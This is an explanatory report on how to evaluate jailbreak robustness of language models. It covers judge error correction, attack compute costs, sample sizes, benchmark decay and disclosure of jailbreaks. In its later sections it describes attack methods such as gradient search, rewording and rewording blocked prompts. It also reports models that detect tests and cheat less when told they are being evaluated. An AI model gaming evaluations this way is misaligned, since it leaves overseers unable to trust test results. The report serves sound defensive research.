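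A jailbreak may get past a model's refusals but make its answers less useful to the attacker. Souly and colleagues tested this with 37 jailbreaks. They applied the jailbreaks to harmful requests for Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety behaviour, so that refusals couldn't explain any drop in quality. They also applied them to 171 harmless multiple-choice questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals in ordinary models tended to damage the answers most. There were exceptions, and Souly and colleagues single out PAIR and PAP as effective.

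Jailbreaks may not impair newer models in this way. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) reports that leading models stay capable after a jailbreak. One possible reason for the difference is that many older jailbreaks disguised requests with odd encodings, which a weaker model could easily misread. The 2024 result therefore shouldn't be used to argue that a jailbroken model is too confused to be dangerous.

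A benchmark can measure how much a jailbreak reduces a model's accuracy by applying it to harmless questions with known answers. If the model gets 80% right normally and 78% with the jailbreak, an attacker loses little. If the score falls to 40%, a high attack success rate probably overstates the danger.

### Validating a judge and correcting its rate

The studies above suggest the following procedure:

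1. Write down what counts as success for each type of harm, with examples of borderline replies.
2. Fix the judge's version, instructions and threshold, and use a different judge from the one that guides the attack.
3. Draw a random sample of replies for each model and attack, including replies that the judge passed as safe.
4. Have at least two people label the sample without seeing the judge's verdict, the model's name or the attack's name, and settle their disagreements.
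5. Calculate TPR and FPR separately for each model, attack and type of harm, as far as the sample allows.
6. Correct the measured rate, and report it with its margin of error beside the uncorrected one.

The separate figures in step 5 can matter a great deal. Timm and colleagues found that their automated judges agreed with people on 89.0% of 600 replies and rarely flagged harmless ones. But the judges missed 33% of the true jailbreaks in biology, compared with 11.4% in cyberattacks. If we ignore false positives, a measured attack success rate of 40% would mean a true rate of about 60% in biology and 45% in cyberattacks.

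For step 6, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends a formula from 1978, which rearranges the equation for the measured ASR:

true ASR = (measured ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For the two equally safe models in the example, this gives (0.46 − 0.16) / 0.60 and (0.60 − 0.30) / 0.60. Both equal 50%, so the false difference disappears.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the formula works only if the judge does better than guessing, meaning that its TPR is higher than its FPR. If the two are nearly equal, the denominator is close to zero and a tiny error in either one can change the result greatly. No correction can produce a reliable result from judges as poor as those in the coin-flip audit.

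The labelled sample also has to be large. Beyer and colleagues suggest checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence, which should reveal a badly broken judge but is too few to correct the ASR precisely. Suppose 50 of the 100 replies are harmless and the judge flags five of them as harmful. The estimated FPR is 10%, but the true value could plausibly be from 3% to 22%. With a TPR of 90% and a measured ASR of 40%, the corrected ASR is 37.5%, but it could be as low as 27% or as high as 42%.

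The same problem has appeared in other kinds of language-model evaluation. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one estimate of a judge's errors was based on three examples, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), correction reduced the difference between two conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2, with an uncertainty interval from −14.6 to +19.7, so the data couldn't show which condition had the higher rate.

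*A Coin Flip for Safety* multiplies the ASR by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. This simpler correction accounts for false positives but not for harmful replies that the judge missed. Precision also depends on how common harmful replies are. A judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10% has a precision of 90% if half of the replies are harmful, but only 32% if 5% are. A tester therefore can't apply the precision measured on one attack to another.

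The 1978 formula doesn't apply to attacks with many attempts if TPR and FPR were measured on single replies, because the judge's errors build up over the attempts. The simplest remedy is to have people check the winning reply for each request. If the judge counts 40 of 100 requests as broken and people confirm 28 of the winning replies, the confirmed ASR is 28%. The true rate may be higher, since some of the replies that nobody read could be harmful.

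## How can testing be cheap without being weak?

At its standard settings, GCG, the gradient search for jailbreaks, runs for 500 steps and tries 512 candidate texts at each step. That takes 256,000 passes through the target model for one harmful request, and 25.6 million for 100 requests. PAIR, the rewriting attack, takes up to 60,000 passes through a model per request, according to *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*. The gap in computation is much wider than the gap in passes, because each pass in PAIR produces one token, while each pass in GCG processes a whole text of perhaps 100 tokens.

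Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, ran 250 steps of GCG and five other attacks in an average of 29 minutes per request on an H100, a GPU used in data centres. A full 500 steps should therefore take less than an hour. At one hour per request and $3 per GPU-hour, the bill grows like this:

| Test | Searches | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 100 requests, one model | 100 | $300 |
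| The same with ten random seeds, to see how much luck matters | 1,000 | $3,000 |
| The same for ten models | 10,000 | $30,000 |

Ehghaghi and colleagues limited their gradient search to 10 steps of 128 candidates, 1/200 of the standard number of evaluations. One run over 200 requests still took 3 to 10 hours on a slower GPU. For nine models and ten seeds, that comes to 270 to 900 GPU-hours, and the two other attacks added 90 to 180. By the estimate above, a full-length search on the same models, seeds and requests would cost up to $54,000. A large AI company could easily afford this, but most university groups could not, and the money would cover only one attack, not adapted to any defence.

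Testers pay by the token to attack a closed model. *OpenRT* (2026) compared attacks on GPT-5.2. The simplest attacks used fewer than 200,000 tokens each, and several others used 1.6 to 3.3 million. GPTFuzzer, which keeps varying known jailbreaks, generated 6.19 million tokens of output, not counting input.

Testers don't always need this much compute. If an attack that takes little compute succeeds, the model is weak, and a more compute-intensive attack could only confirm that. The more intensive methods matter when these attacks fail.

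### Stopping early and starting cheap

The simplest way to reduce computation is to stop attacking a request after the first success. If a search succeeds on 80 of 100 requests within the first tenth of its steps, stopping early saves at least 72% of the work. It saves nothing when every attack fails, so testing robust models still takes a lot of computation.

The main risk of stopping at the first flagged reply is that the reply is harmless. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that this was often the case with Best-of-N. If a person checks the reply and overrules the judge, the search has to restart. Stopping early also leaves testers with no record of how reliably the attack works.

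Testers can also run attacks that need little compute on every request, then run the more compute-intensive ones only on the requests that the first attacks failed to break, as AutoAttack does with images. If templates break 150 of 200 requests, gradient search has to run on only 50, which cuts its compute by three quarters. The combined success rate stays the same, but testers no longer learn how well gradient search works on its own. If it breaks 10 of the remaining 50, its 20% success rate applies only to the hardest requests.

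*Securing the AI Agent* (2026) uses a similar order for agents. It starts with direct questions and moves on to role-play, encoded text and open jailbreaks only when the agent refuses. If the agent seems to lack a capability, such as document search, the tester sends at most one light probe for attacks that depend on it. This saves money but can miss a weakness if the initial survey overlooked a tool.

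*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) studies how to use results from earlier requests to decide which attacks to try first on later ones. A scheduler like this could neglect an attack that works only on unusual requests. It could also run different attacks on two models, which would make their scores harder to compare.

Screening many candidate jailbreaks on a few requests, as FAR.AI does, lets some through by luck. If 1,000 candidates each work on 30% of requests and are screened on eight, about 11 will succeed on six or more by chance and appear to work at least 75% of the time. The final score therefore has to come from new requests.

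A trained attacker, such as Indirect Harmfulness Optimization, can be reused, which spreads the compute used to train it over every later test. If it fails on a model much stronger or weaker than the one it trained on, testers should retrain it on that model before calling the model robust.

### More replies instead of more steps

An attack can use less computation and become stronger if it takes fewer steps to improve the prompt and samples more replies. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that most search attacks spend almost all their computation improving the prompt and then sample a single reply. One step of GCG takes about 92 times as much computation as sampling one more reply of 256 tokens. For the other four attacks they studied, the ratio ranges from 35 to 392.

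The table shows GCG's success rates on 100 requests from HarmBench. The last row gives the computation per request, with one reply as the unit.

| Target | 250 steps, 1 reply | 5 steps, 50 replies | 250 steps, 50 replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (1B) | 20% | 44% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 37% | 46% | 79% |
| Llama 3 (8B) with Circuit Breakers | 2% | 7% | 11% |
| Llama 2 (7B), trained to recover after starting to comply | 4% | 4% | 52% |
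| Computation | 23,001 | 510 | 23,050 |

On the first three models, the short search with 50 replies beat the long search with one reply, using about one forty-fifth of the computation. On the Llama 2 model, the short search found almost no successful attacks, while the long search with 50 replies succeeded on half the requests. A tester who had used only the short search would have badly overestimated that model's robustness. Drawing 50 replies after a long search adds almost no computation, so it is worth doing.

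These figures come from StrongREJECT's small judge, which often flags harmless replies, so the true rates could be much lower, especially with 50 replies.

### Testing on fewer requests

Researchers often save money by testing only part of a benchmark. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* lists papers that used 40, 50, 100 or 159 requests, often with little explanation of how they chose them. Later researchers then have to pay to rerun every earlier method on the same subset to make a fair comparison.

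For tests of ordinary ability, a well-chosen subset of questions can work well. *EffiEval* (2025) selects 5% of a benchmark's questions and still ranks models in nearly the same order as the full set. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) compares 11 ways of estimating a model's full score from at most 50 questions, using complete results from other models. When the new model resembled those models, a simple regression on randomly chosen questions had an average error 37% smaller than simply averaging the new model's scores on those questions. But when the new models were better than all the earlier ones, most methods did no better than the simple average.

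A new defence is meant to make a model behave differently from earlier models, so predicting its behaviour from theirs is risky. The plain average of a random sample is less precise, but it doesn't require the new model to resemble earlier ones. A benchmark should therefore publish one random subset for everyone to use, instead of letting each team pick its own.

### Predicting the expensive result

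*Fast Proxies* asks whether a quick test can predict the result of a slow one. The slow test combined six attacks, which together tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, and counted a request as broken if any prompt worked. Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues ran it on 33 open models, for a total of more than seven million attempts. They compared it with three quick tests:

- **Direct prompting** sends the plain request once.
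- **Prefilling** writes the first words of the model's reply for it.
- **Embedding attacks** use gradients to alter the numbers that represent the words inside the model, which an outside user can't do.

The slow test took 1,731 seconds per request. Direct prompting and prefilling took about one second each, and the embedding attack took about five. For 300 requests, the slow test would take 144 GPU-hours (about $433), and direct prompting would take five minutes (about 25 cents).

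Direct prompting best predicted how the slow test ranked models from different families. Its rank correlation with the slow test was 0.94, where 1 would mean the same order. On another measure of rank agreement it scored 0.83, meaning it put roughly one pair of models in 12 in the wrong order. It couldn't predict the slow test's success rate, because it seldom succeeded on more than 5% of requests except on models that the slow test broke almost completely. The embedding attack evidently had the best linear correlation, 0.87.

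Direct prompting also needs at least 50 requests, and more as models improve. If a model complies with 1% of plain requests, a test of 50 will find no successes about 60% of the time, and the test can't distinguish between models that score zero.

The prediction could easily fail for a new defence. A filter that recognises plainly worded harmful requests would cut the success rate of direct prompting to zero without stopping a disguised request. Safety training can also make the quick test misleading if, as Ehghaghi and colleagues found with one model, it helps against rewriting but not against gradient search. Developers could also train a model to pass the quick test once the test counted towards a ranking.

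Even a perfect prediction would only match the slow test's result, and that test used the attacks' recommended settings without adapting them to any defence. None of the 33 models had many more than ten billion parameters, and *Fast Proxies* calls for checks on larger models and other attacks. The quick test seems most useful for choosing between versions of a model during training, where a wrong choice does little harm.

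### How many requests are enough?

Suppose an attack succeeds on 10 of 100 requests. The requests are a sample of all the harmful things that someone might ask, so the true rate could be higher or lower than 10%. A good way to calculate the 95% interval is Wilson's formula:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed rate, n is the number of requests and z is 1.96. The result runs from about 6% to 17%. With 1,000 requests and the same observed rate, it would run from 8.3% to 12.0%.

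*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) recommends Wilson's formula or a Bayesian one for tests with fewer than a few hundred items. In the paper's simulations, 95% intervals from the more common formula, p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), contained the true value only 92.5% of the time at n = 100. When no attack succeeds, that formula gives a useless interval of 0% to 0%, while Wilson's gives 0% to 3.7% for zero successes in 100.

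Comparing two models takes more requests than most people would guess. The table shows roughly how many requests per model give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level.

| True success rates | Different requests for each model | Same requests for both |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 30% | 60 | 40 |
| 10% and 20% | 200 | 110 |
| 10% and 15% | 690 | 350 |
| 10% and 12% | 3,840 | 1,930 |

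If each model is tested on a different set of 100 requests, the test would detect the difference between 10% and 15% only about one time in five. Using the same requests for both models helps because some requests are easier to jailbreak on any model, and comparing the models request by request removes that variation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) calls this a "free" gain in precision. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between the two models' results.

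In the GCG results above, the attack's success rate with one reply was 17 points higher on Llama 3.1 than on Gemma, a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance. With 50 replies it was 8 points higher on Gemma, but a gap that size would arise by chance about 13% of the time if the samples were independent. The results therefore show that Gemma's apparent advantage disappears with more replies, but they don't show that Llama is more robust. Leaderboards have the same problem. *evalci* (2026) reanalysed a public comparison of models and found that a third of the gaps between models ranked next to each other were not statistically significant.

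Repeating a test with ten seeds doesn't turn 100 requests into 1,000. Following Miller, the variance of the average is

(V + W/K) / n

where V is the variation between requests, W is the variation between runs on the same request, and K is the number of runs. More runs reduce only the second part. If a tester can afford 1,000 runs, 1,000 requests with one run each give a more precise average than 100 requests with ten runs each. Once a benchmark has no more requests, repeated runs are still worthwhile. On ordinary benchmarks, *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions, and that averaging it out can reveal differences several times smaller.

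A small test is enough to detect a large effect. Fewer than 20 requests per model can distinguish a 10% success rate from a 60% one, so a researcher who breaks a supposedly strong defence doesn't need a large benchmark to show it.

### A cheap test for everyone, a costly one for strong claims

*LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* proposes that each new dataset come with a small fixed subset for everyday experiments, while main claims still require the full set. It warns that researchers may stop running the full test if reviewers accept results from the small one. A benchmark could extend this idea from the requests to the attacks:

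| | Cheap test | Costly test |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | A fixed random subset of 100 | The full set, with at least 350 shared requests if five-point differences matter |
| Attacks | Plain requests, templates, rewriting and a short search, with 50 replies to the final prompts | The same attacks first, then full-length searches and attacks fitted to the defence on the survivors |
| Seeds | One | Several |
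| Human checks | Winning replies | Winning replies and a random sample of the rest |
| Claims it can support | The model is weak, or one version looks more promising than another | The defence withstands the stated attacker, or is better than another defence |

Based on the GPU-hours reported by Ehghaghi and colleagues, running templates, rewriting and a short gradient search on 100 requests would take about 2 to 6 GPU-hours, not counting the extra replies. At the same price, that would cost $6 to $18, which a student could afford.

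A model that does badly on the cheap test doesn't need the costly one. Testers should go on to it when they see any of these signs:

- The developer wants to call the model robust, or will use the result to decide on a release.
- The cheap attacks succeed rarely or never.
- The defence is of a new kind, or its designers knew which attacks the cheap test contains.
- One type of attack does much better than the others, or the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out.
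- The interval includes a pass mark or a competitor's score.
- People overturn many of the judge's verdicts.

The organisers should also run the more intensive test on a few randomly chosen entries that show none of these signs. Otherwise they would not know how often the lighter test misses a weak model.

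## How can a benchmark stay valid after publication?

Once a benchmark is public, developers can prepare for it, and scores may improve without the models becoming harder to attack. Suppose a company trains its chatbot to refuse the 100 requests in a published collection. The attack success rate (ASR) on those requests falls from 40% to 5%, but attackers who want something slightly different still succeed 40% of the time, so the benchmark score no longer shows what an attacker could do.

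A benchmark can decay in at least five ways, and some are much better documented than others.

### How scores lose their meaning

The best-documented problem is that defences come to fit the known attacks. MeanSparse, for instance, seemed to make the top CIFAR-10 model more robust under AutoAttack, until a better-fitted attack removed the gain. This can happen even if nobody designs a defence around AutoAttack. If researchers each try twenty ideas and submit whichever scores best, some of the submissions will be ideas that happen to interfere with the attack. Defences against prompt injection may have the same problem, since *LLMail-Inject* (2025) notes that researchers have proposed many of them but done little systematic testing against attackers who adapt.

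Attacks can also overfit to particular defences. Before RobustBench, researchers kept testing new attacks on the same two well-known defended models for each image dataset, and Croce and colleagues suspected that some attacks had become specialised to those models.

A second worry is that test items enter the training data of later models. Gray Swan keeps its items private as a precaution against this, but has not measured the effect. For adversarial benchmarks, an effect on scores is best treated as a plausible conjecture. Even its direction is uncertain, since a model might learn to refuse the published requests or learn from published jailbreaks how to answer them.

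Providers also block the exact prompts that circulate. The evidence for this is mostly the experience of professional testers. Timm and colleagues, for example, expected copied prompts to work badly and adapted them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. If a fix blocks the whole class, the model is more robust and its better score is valid. A tester can check this by rewording a blocked prompt. If the new version works, the provider has blocked only the original wording.

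A hosted model can change while its name stays the same, as Claude Fable 5 did when Anthropic repaired it in summer 2026. Unannounced changes are harder to document because outsiders see only the model's replies. Announced updates can also make results out of date quickly. Timm and colleagues tested Grok 4.3 in the week of 29 June 2026 and Grok 4.5 two weeks later. The number of expert-designed universal jailbreaks fell from 10 to zero in biology but stayed about the same or rose in the other four domains.

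### Models that recognise a test

The remaining possibility is that a model detects that it is being tested and behaves differently. Models do detect tests. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models almost never showed this awareness at first, but within a few months showed it nearly as often as American models. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

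It is less clear how this affects scores. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. All six models did worse in the tests, whereas models trying to look good would be expected to do better there. Telling an agent that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its score, but telling it the test's true purpose changed the score substantially, and telling it a false purpose moved the score in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

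A quick experiment posted on the forum LessWrong, peralice (2026), *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a large effect in the more familiar direction. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs in an environment built to tempt it, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the findings tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. The result may also be compatible with OpenAI's, because the added line revealed something about the test's purpose as well as its existence.

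Neither experiment measured jailbreaks or prompt injection, so the idea that recognizing a test distorts robustness scores is still conjecture. The risk seems greater in tests of AI agents. A request for help with a chemical weapon reads much the same from a tester as from a criminal, but a simulated bank with four customers may look obviously artificial. Publication could increase the risk, because a model trained on text about a benchmark may be able to identify both the test and its purpose.

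### Publishing everything

RobustBench counters fitted defences by letting anyone attack its entries and ranking each by its lowest known accuracy. It also offers at least 80 of the models in a common format, so attackers don't have to rebuild them. If the automatic warning indicates that a score may be unreliable, the maintainers run further attacks. Croce and colleagues say they will replace AutoAttack if another attack that needs no tuning consistently beats it with a similar amount of computation.

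This approach depends on people evaluating the defenses. An earlier site, RobustML, ran no standard attack and relied only on outside evaluations, which Croce and colleagues say were too rare to give a full picture of the field. Replacing the standard attack would also mean retesting old entries. If each of the 98 defended CIFAR-10 classifiers took the 11.8 hours that one fairly large network needed, retesting them all would take about 48 days on a single graphics processor.

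Image classifier benchmarks can publish their attacks in full because an altered picture of a frog harms nobody. JailbreakBench's public archive of jailbreaks lets a sceptic check old claims, but it also lets criminals look for a prompt that still works. Providers can use the archive to block the stored prompts, which makes it less useful for testing new models. It remains good evidence about the model that the attackers originally tested.

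### Gray Swan's private benchmark

The security company Gray Swan keeps the test items private in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which it launched on 1 December 2026. Its researchers write the items, run new models on them, and publish each model's results with a log of changes. The tracker has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Two of the benchmarks, each covering 54 models, measure how well safeguards hold against single-message and longer jailbreaks that seek help with chemical or biological weapons.

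New attacks come from Gray Swan's Arena, where members of the public compete for prizes by attacking models whose names they don't know. Gray Swan has run 19 challenges since September 2024, covering 147 models and 8.5 million conversations, and has paid more than $1 million in prizes. In the challenge held from 16 to 27 November 2026, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

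Private test items and new attacks are a good way to counter leaked test data and defences fitted to the benchmark, but supplying new attacks takes constant effort. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, says in Kahn (2026), *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that fewer people are now able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking agents takes more technical skill than attacking chatbots. The company's Arena community has about 15,000 members, and Fredrikson thinks the number would be falling if the company hadn't worked to keep them.

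Readers also have to trust the owner of a secret benchmark, and Gray Swan does business with the companies it ranks. Kahn reports that it helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Reflection AI sponsored the $300,000 in prizes for its autumn 2026 contest. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that Gray Swan pays for its public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, and sells private evaluations to developers. Faisal also reports that it is preparing 12 more benchmarks with Nvidia, whose models it also ranks.

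Gray Swan's *Find AI Failures Before They Find You* advertises that techniques discovered in the Arena go into Shade, a testing product that the company sells. If the tracker uses similar attacks, only Shade's customers can practise on them. The tracker's change log for 2 December also lists a result for a version of Nvidia's Nemotron labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", so the company apparently ranks a model that carries its own brand.

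None of this shows that the rankings are biased. Google DeepMind is a customer, yet its Gemini 3.8 Flash came last in the tracker's test of cheating, at 62.8%. But an outsider who suspected that figure was wrong couldn't rerun the test to check it.

### Publishing the method and withholding the attacks

Scientists normally publish enough detail for others to repeat their work and find errors. For a jailbreak benchmark, those errors may be in the test items, the judge or the arithmetic, but publishing the details also helps developers prepare for the test and gives attackers working tools. Keeping the details secret protects the test and the public but makes errors harder to find.

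Only some parts of a benchmark are dangerous or easy to train on, so the conflict is smaller than it looks. For FAR.AI's leaderboard, for example, Timm and colleagues published their pass marks, the judge's error rates and the price formula, but redacted details of the successful jailbreaks and identified techniques only by number in some charts. A reader can therefore notice that the $14,200 lower bound doesn't seem to include the savings from screening, but can't check whether a particular jailbreak worked on 75% of requests.

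FAR.AI offers the unredacted report to government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers, who must give their name, organisation and intended use. This allows some independent checking, but FAR.AI decides which researchers count as established, so a student or an unknown critic may not qualify.

FAR.AI also plans to revise its Minimal Standard as attacks and defences improve, for instance by adding attacks that search against the live model. Revision keeps the standard from becoming too easy, but it makes results from different versions hard to compare. An unchanged model could pass version 1.0 and fail version 2.0, so every result should include the version numbers of both the benchmark and the model.

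### Public and private halves

Another compromise is to write one pool of requests, split it at random, publish one half and keep the other private. Researchers can develop methods on the public half, and the organisers can use the private half to check whether the public scores are still valid.

Suppose an attack succeeds on 10% of the public requests and 20% of the private ones. If the requests were divided at random, the halves started out equally difficult, so a gap that isn't due to chance suggests that the model has adapted to the public half. The organisers can check this with a model whose weights were fixed before publication, which should do equally well on both halves. Each half would need about 200 requests to give an 80% chance of detecting a gap of that size.

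Artificial Analysis's Safety Index combines public tests with the company's own test. These tests cover different things, so a gap between their scores is weak evidence that the public tests have become less valid.

The private half also needs protection from the companies being tested. To test a hosted model, the organisers have to send the requests to the provider's servers, where the provider could record them and use them for training. The organisers can ask for an agreement that forbids this, but they may be unable to check that the provider complies. Without such an agreement, they should assume that each round of testing makes the private half less secret.

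Eventually a benchmark's maintainers have to write new requests, and they can publish the old ones so that others can check past results. Writing good replacements takes skilled work. Two outside experts rated each of the 180 most technical requests in FAR.AI's test, for a total of 360 ratings before any revision, and they still partly disagreed about chemistry and explosives.

### Keeping a record of versions

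A record of a test on a hosted model needs at least the date and the model name. It should also include the settings, because repeating the test with different ones might give a different result from the same model. Timm and colleagues report that models are generally harder to jailbreak when they reason for longer. They screened Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at medium reasoning effort, and Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at high. They also list the maximum reply length, which was 8,192 tokens for the models tested under the initial settings and up to 128,000 for the later ones.

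The record should also give the versions of the attacks, the judge and any system prompt. Old results should stay available when new ones appear. For example, Artificial Analysis leaves the launch results in its original article and puts current ones on a separate live leaderboard.

Records alone can't show why a score changed, so organisers should also test an open model, with the same weights and settings, in every round. If its ASR rises from 30% to 45%, the attacks or the judge must have changed, unless the rise is due to chance. If its ASR stays at 30% while a hosted model's falls from 30% to 10%, the hosted model or its filters have probably changed. Reworded prompts and private requests can then help organisers tell whether the provider made the model more robust or just blocked the benchmark's prompts.

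### Telling the provider first

Before publishing an attack that still works, testers can give the provider time to fix it. FAR.AI sent its unredacted report to leading developers before release so they could correct factual errors and improve their safeguards. This makes models safer, but the attacks are no longer a valid test because developers can train against them. Scores should therefore come from runs completed before disclosure, and the next round needs attacks that the developers haven't seen.

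Disclosing jailbreaks to developers is difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the head of FAR.AI, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic had a concrete route for reporting them. Both companies' reward programmes for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks require a confidentiality agreement. Anthropic's terms cover even problems it has already fixed, so a researcher who reports an attack through its programme needs permission to put it in a public benchmark later. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI (now SpaceXAI) about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

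Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 is closer to what a benchmark needs. Anyone can report a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do this for all companies. It would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and give developers limited time to fix the problem before publication. Notifying everyone at once would also make a benchmark fairer, because no developer would get a head start. The proposal is modelled on CERT/CC, a centre that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, but it still depends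 on companies choosing to take part.

Without a fixed deadline, a company could keep the evidence for a bad score secret indefinitely. But some attacks are still unsafe to publish after the deadline. Developers can't repair copies of an open model that people have already downloaded, so attacks on those copies will keep working. For such models, the organisers have to decide what to release based on how much harm the attack could do.
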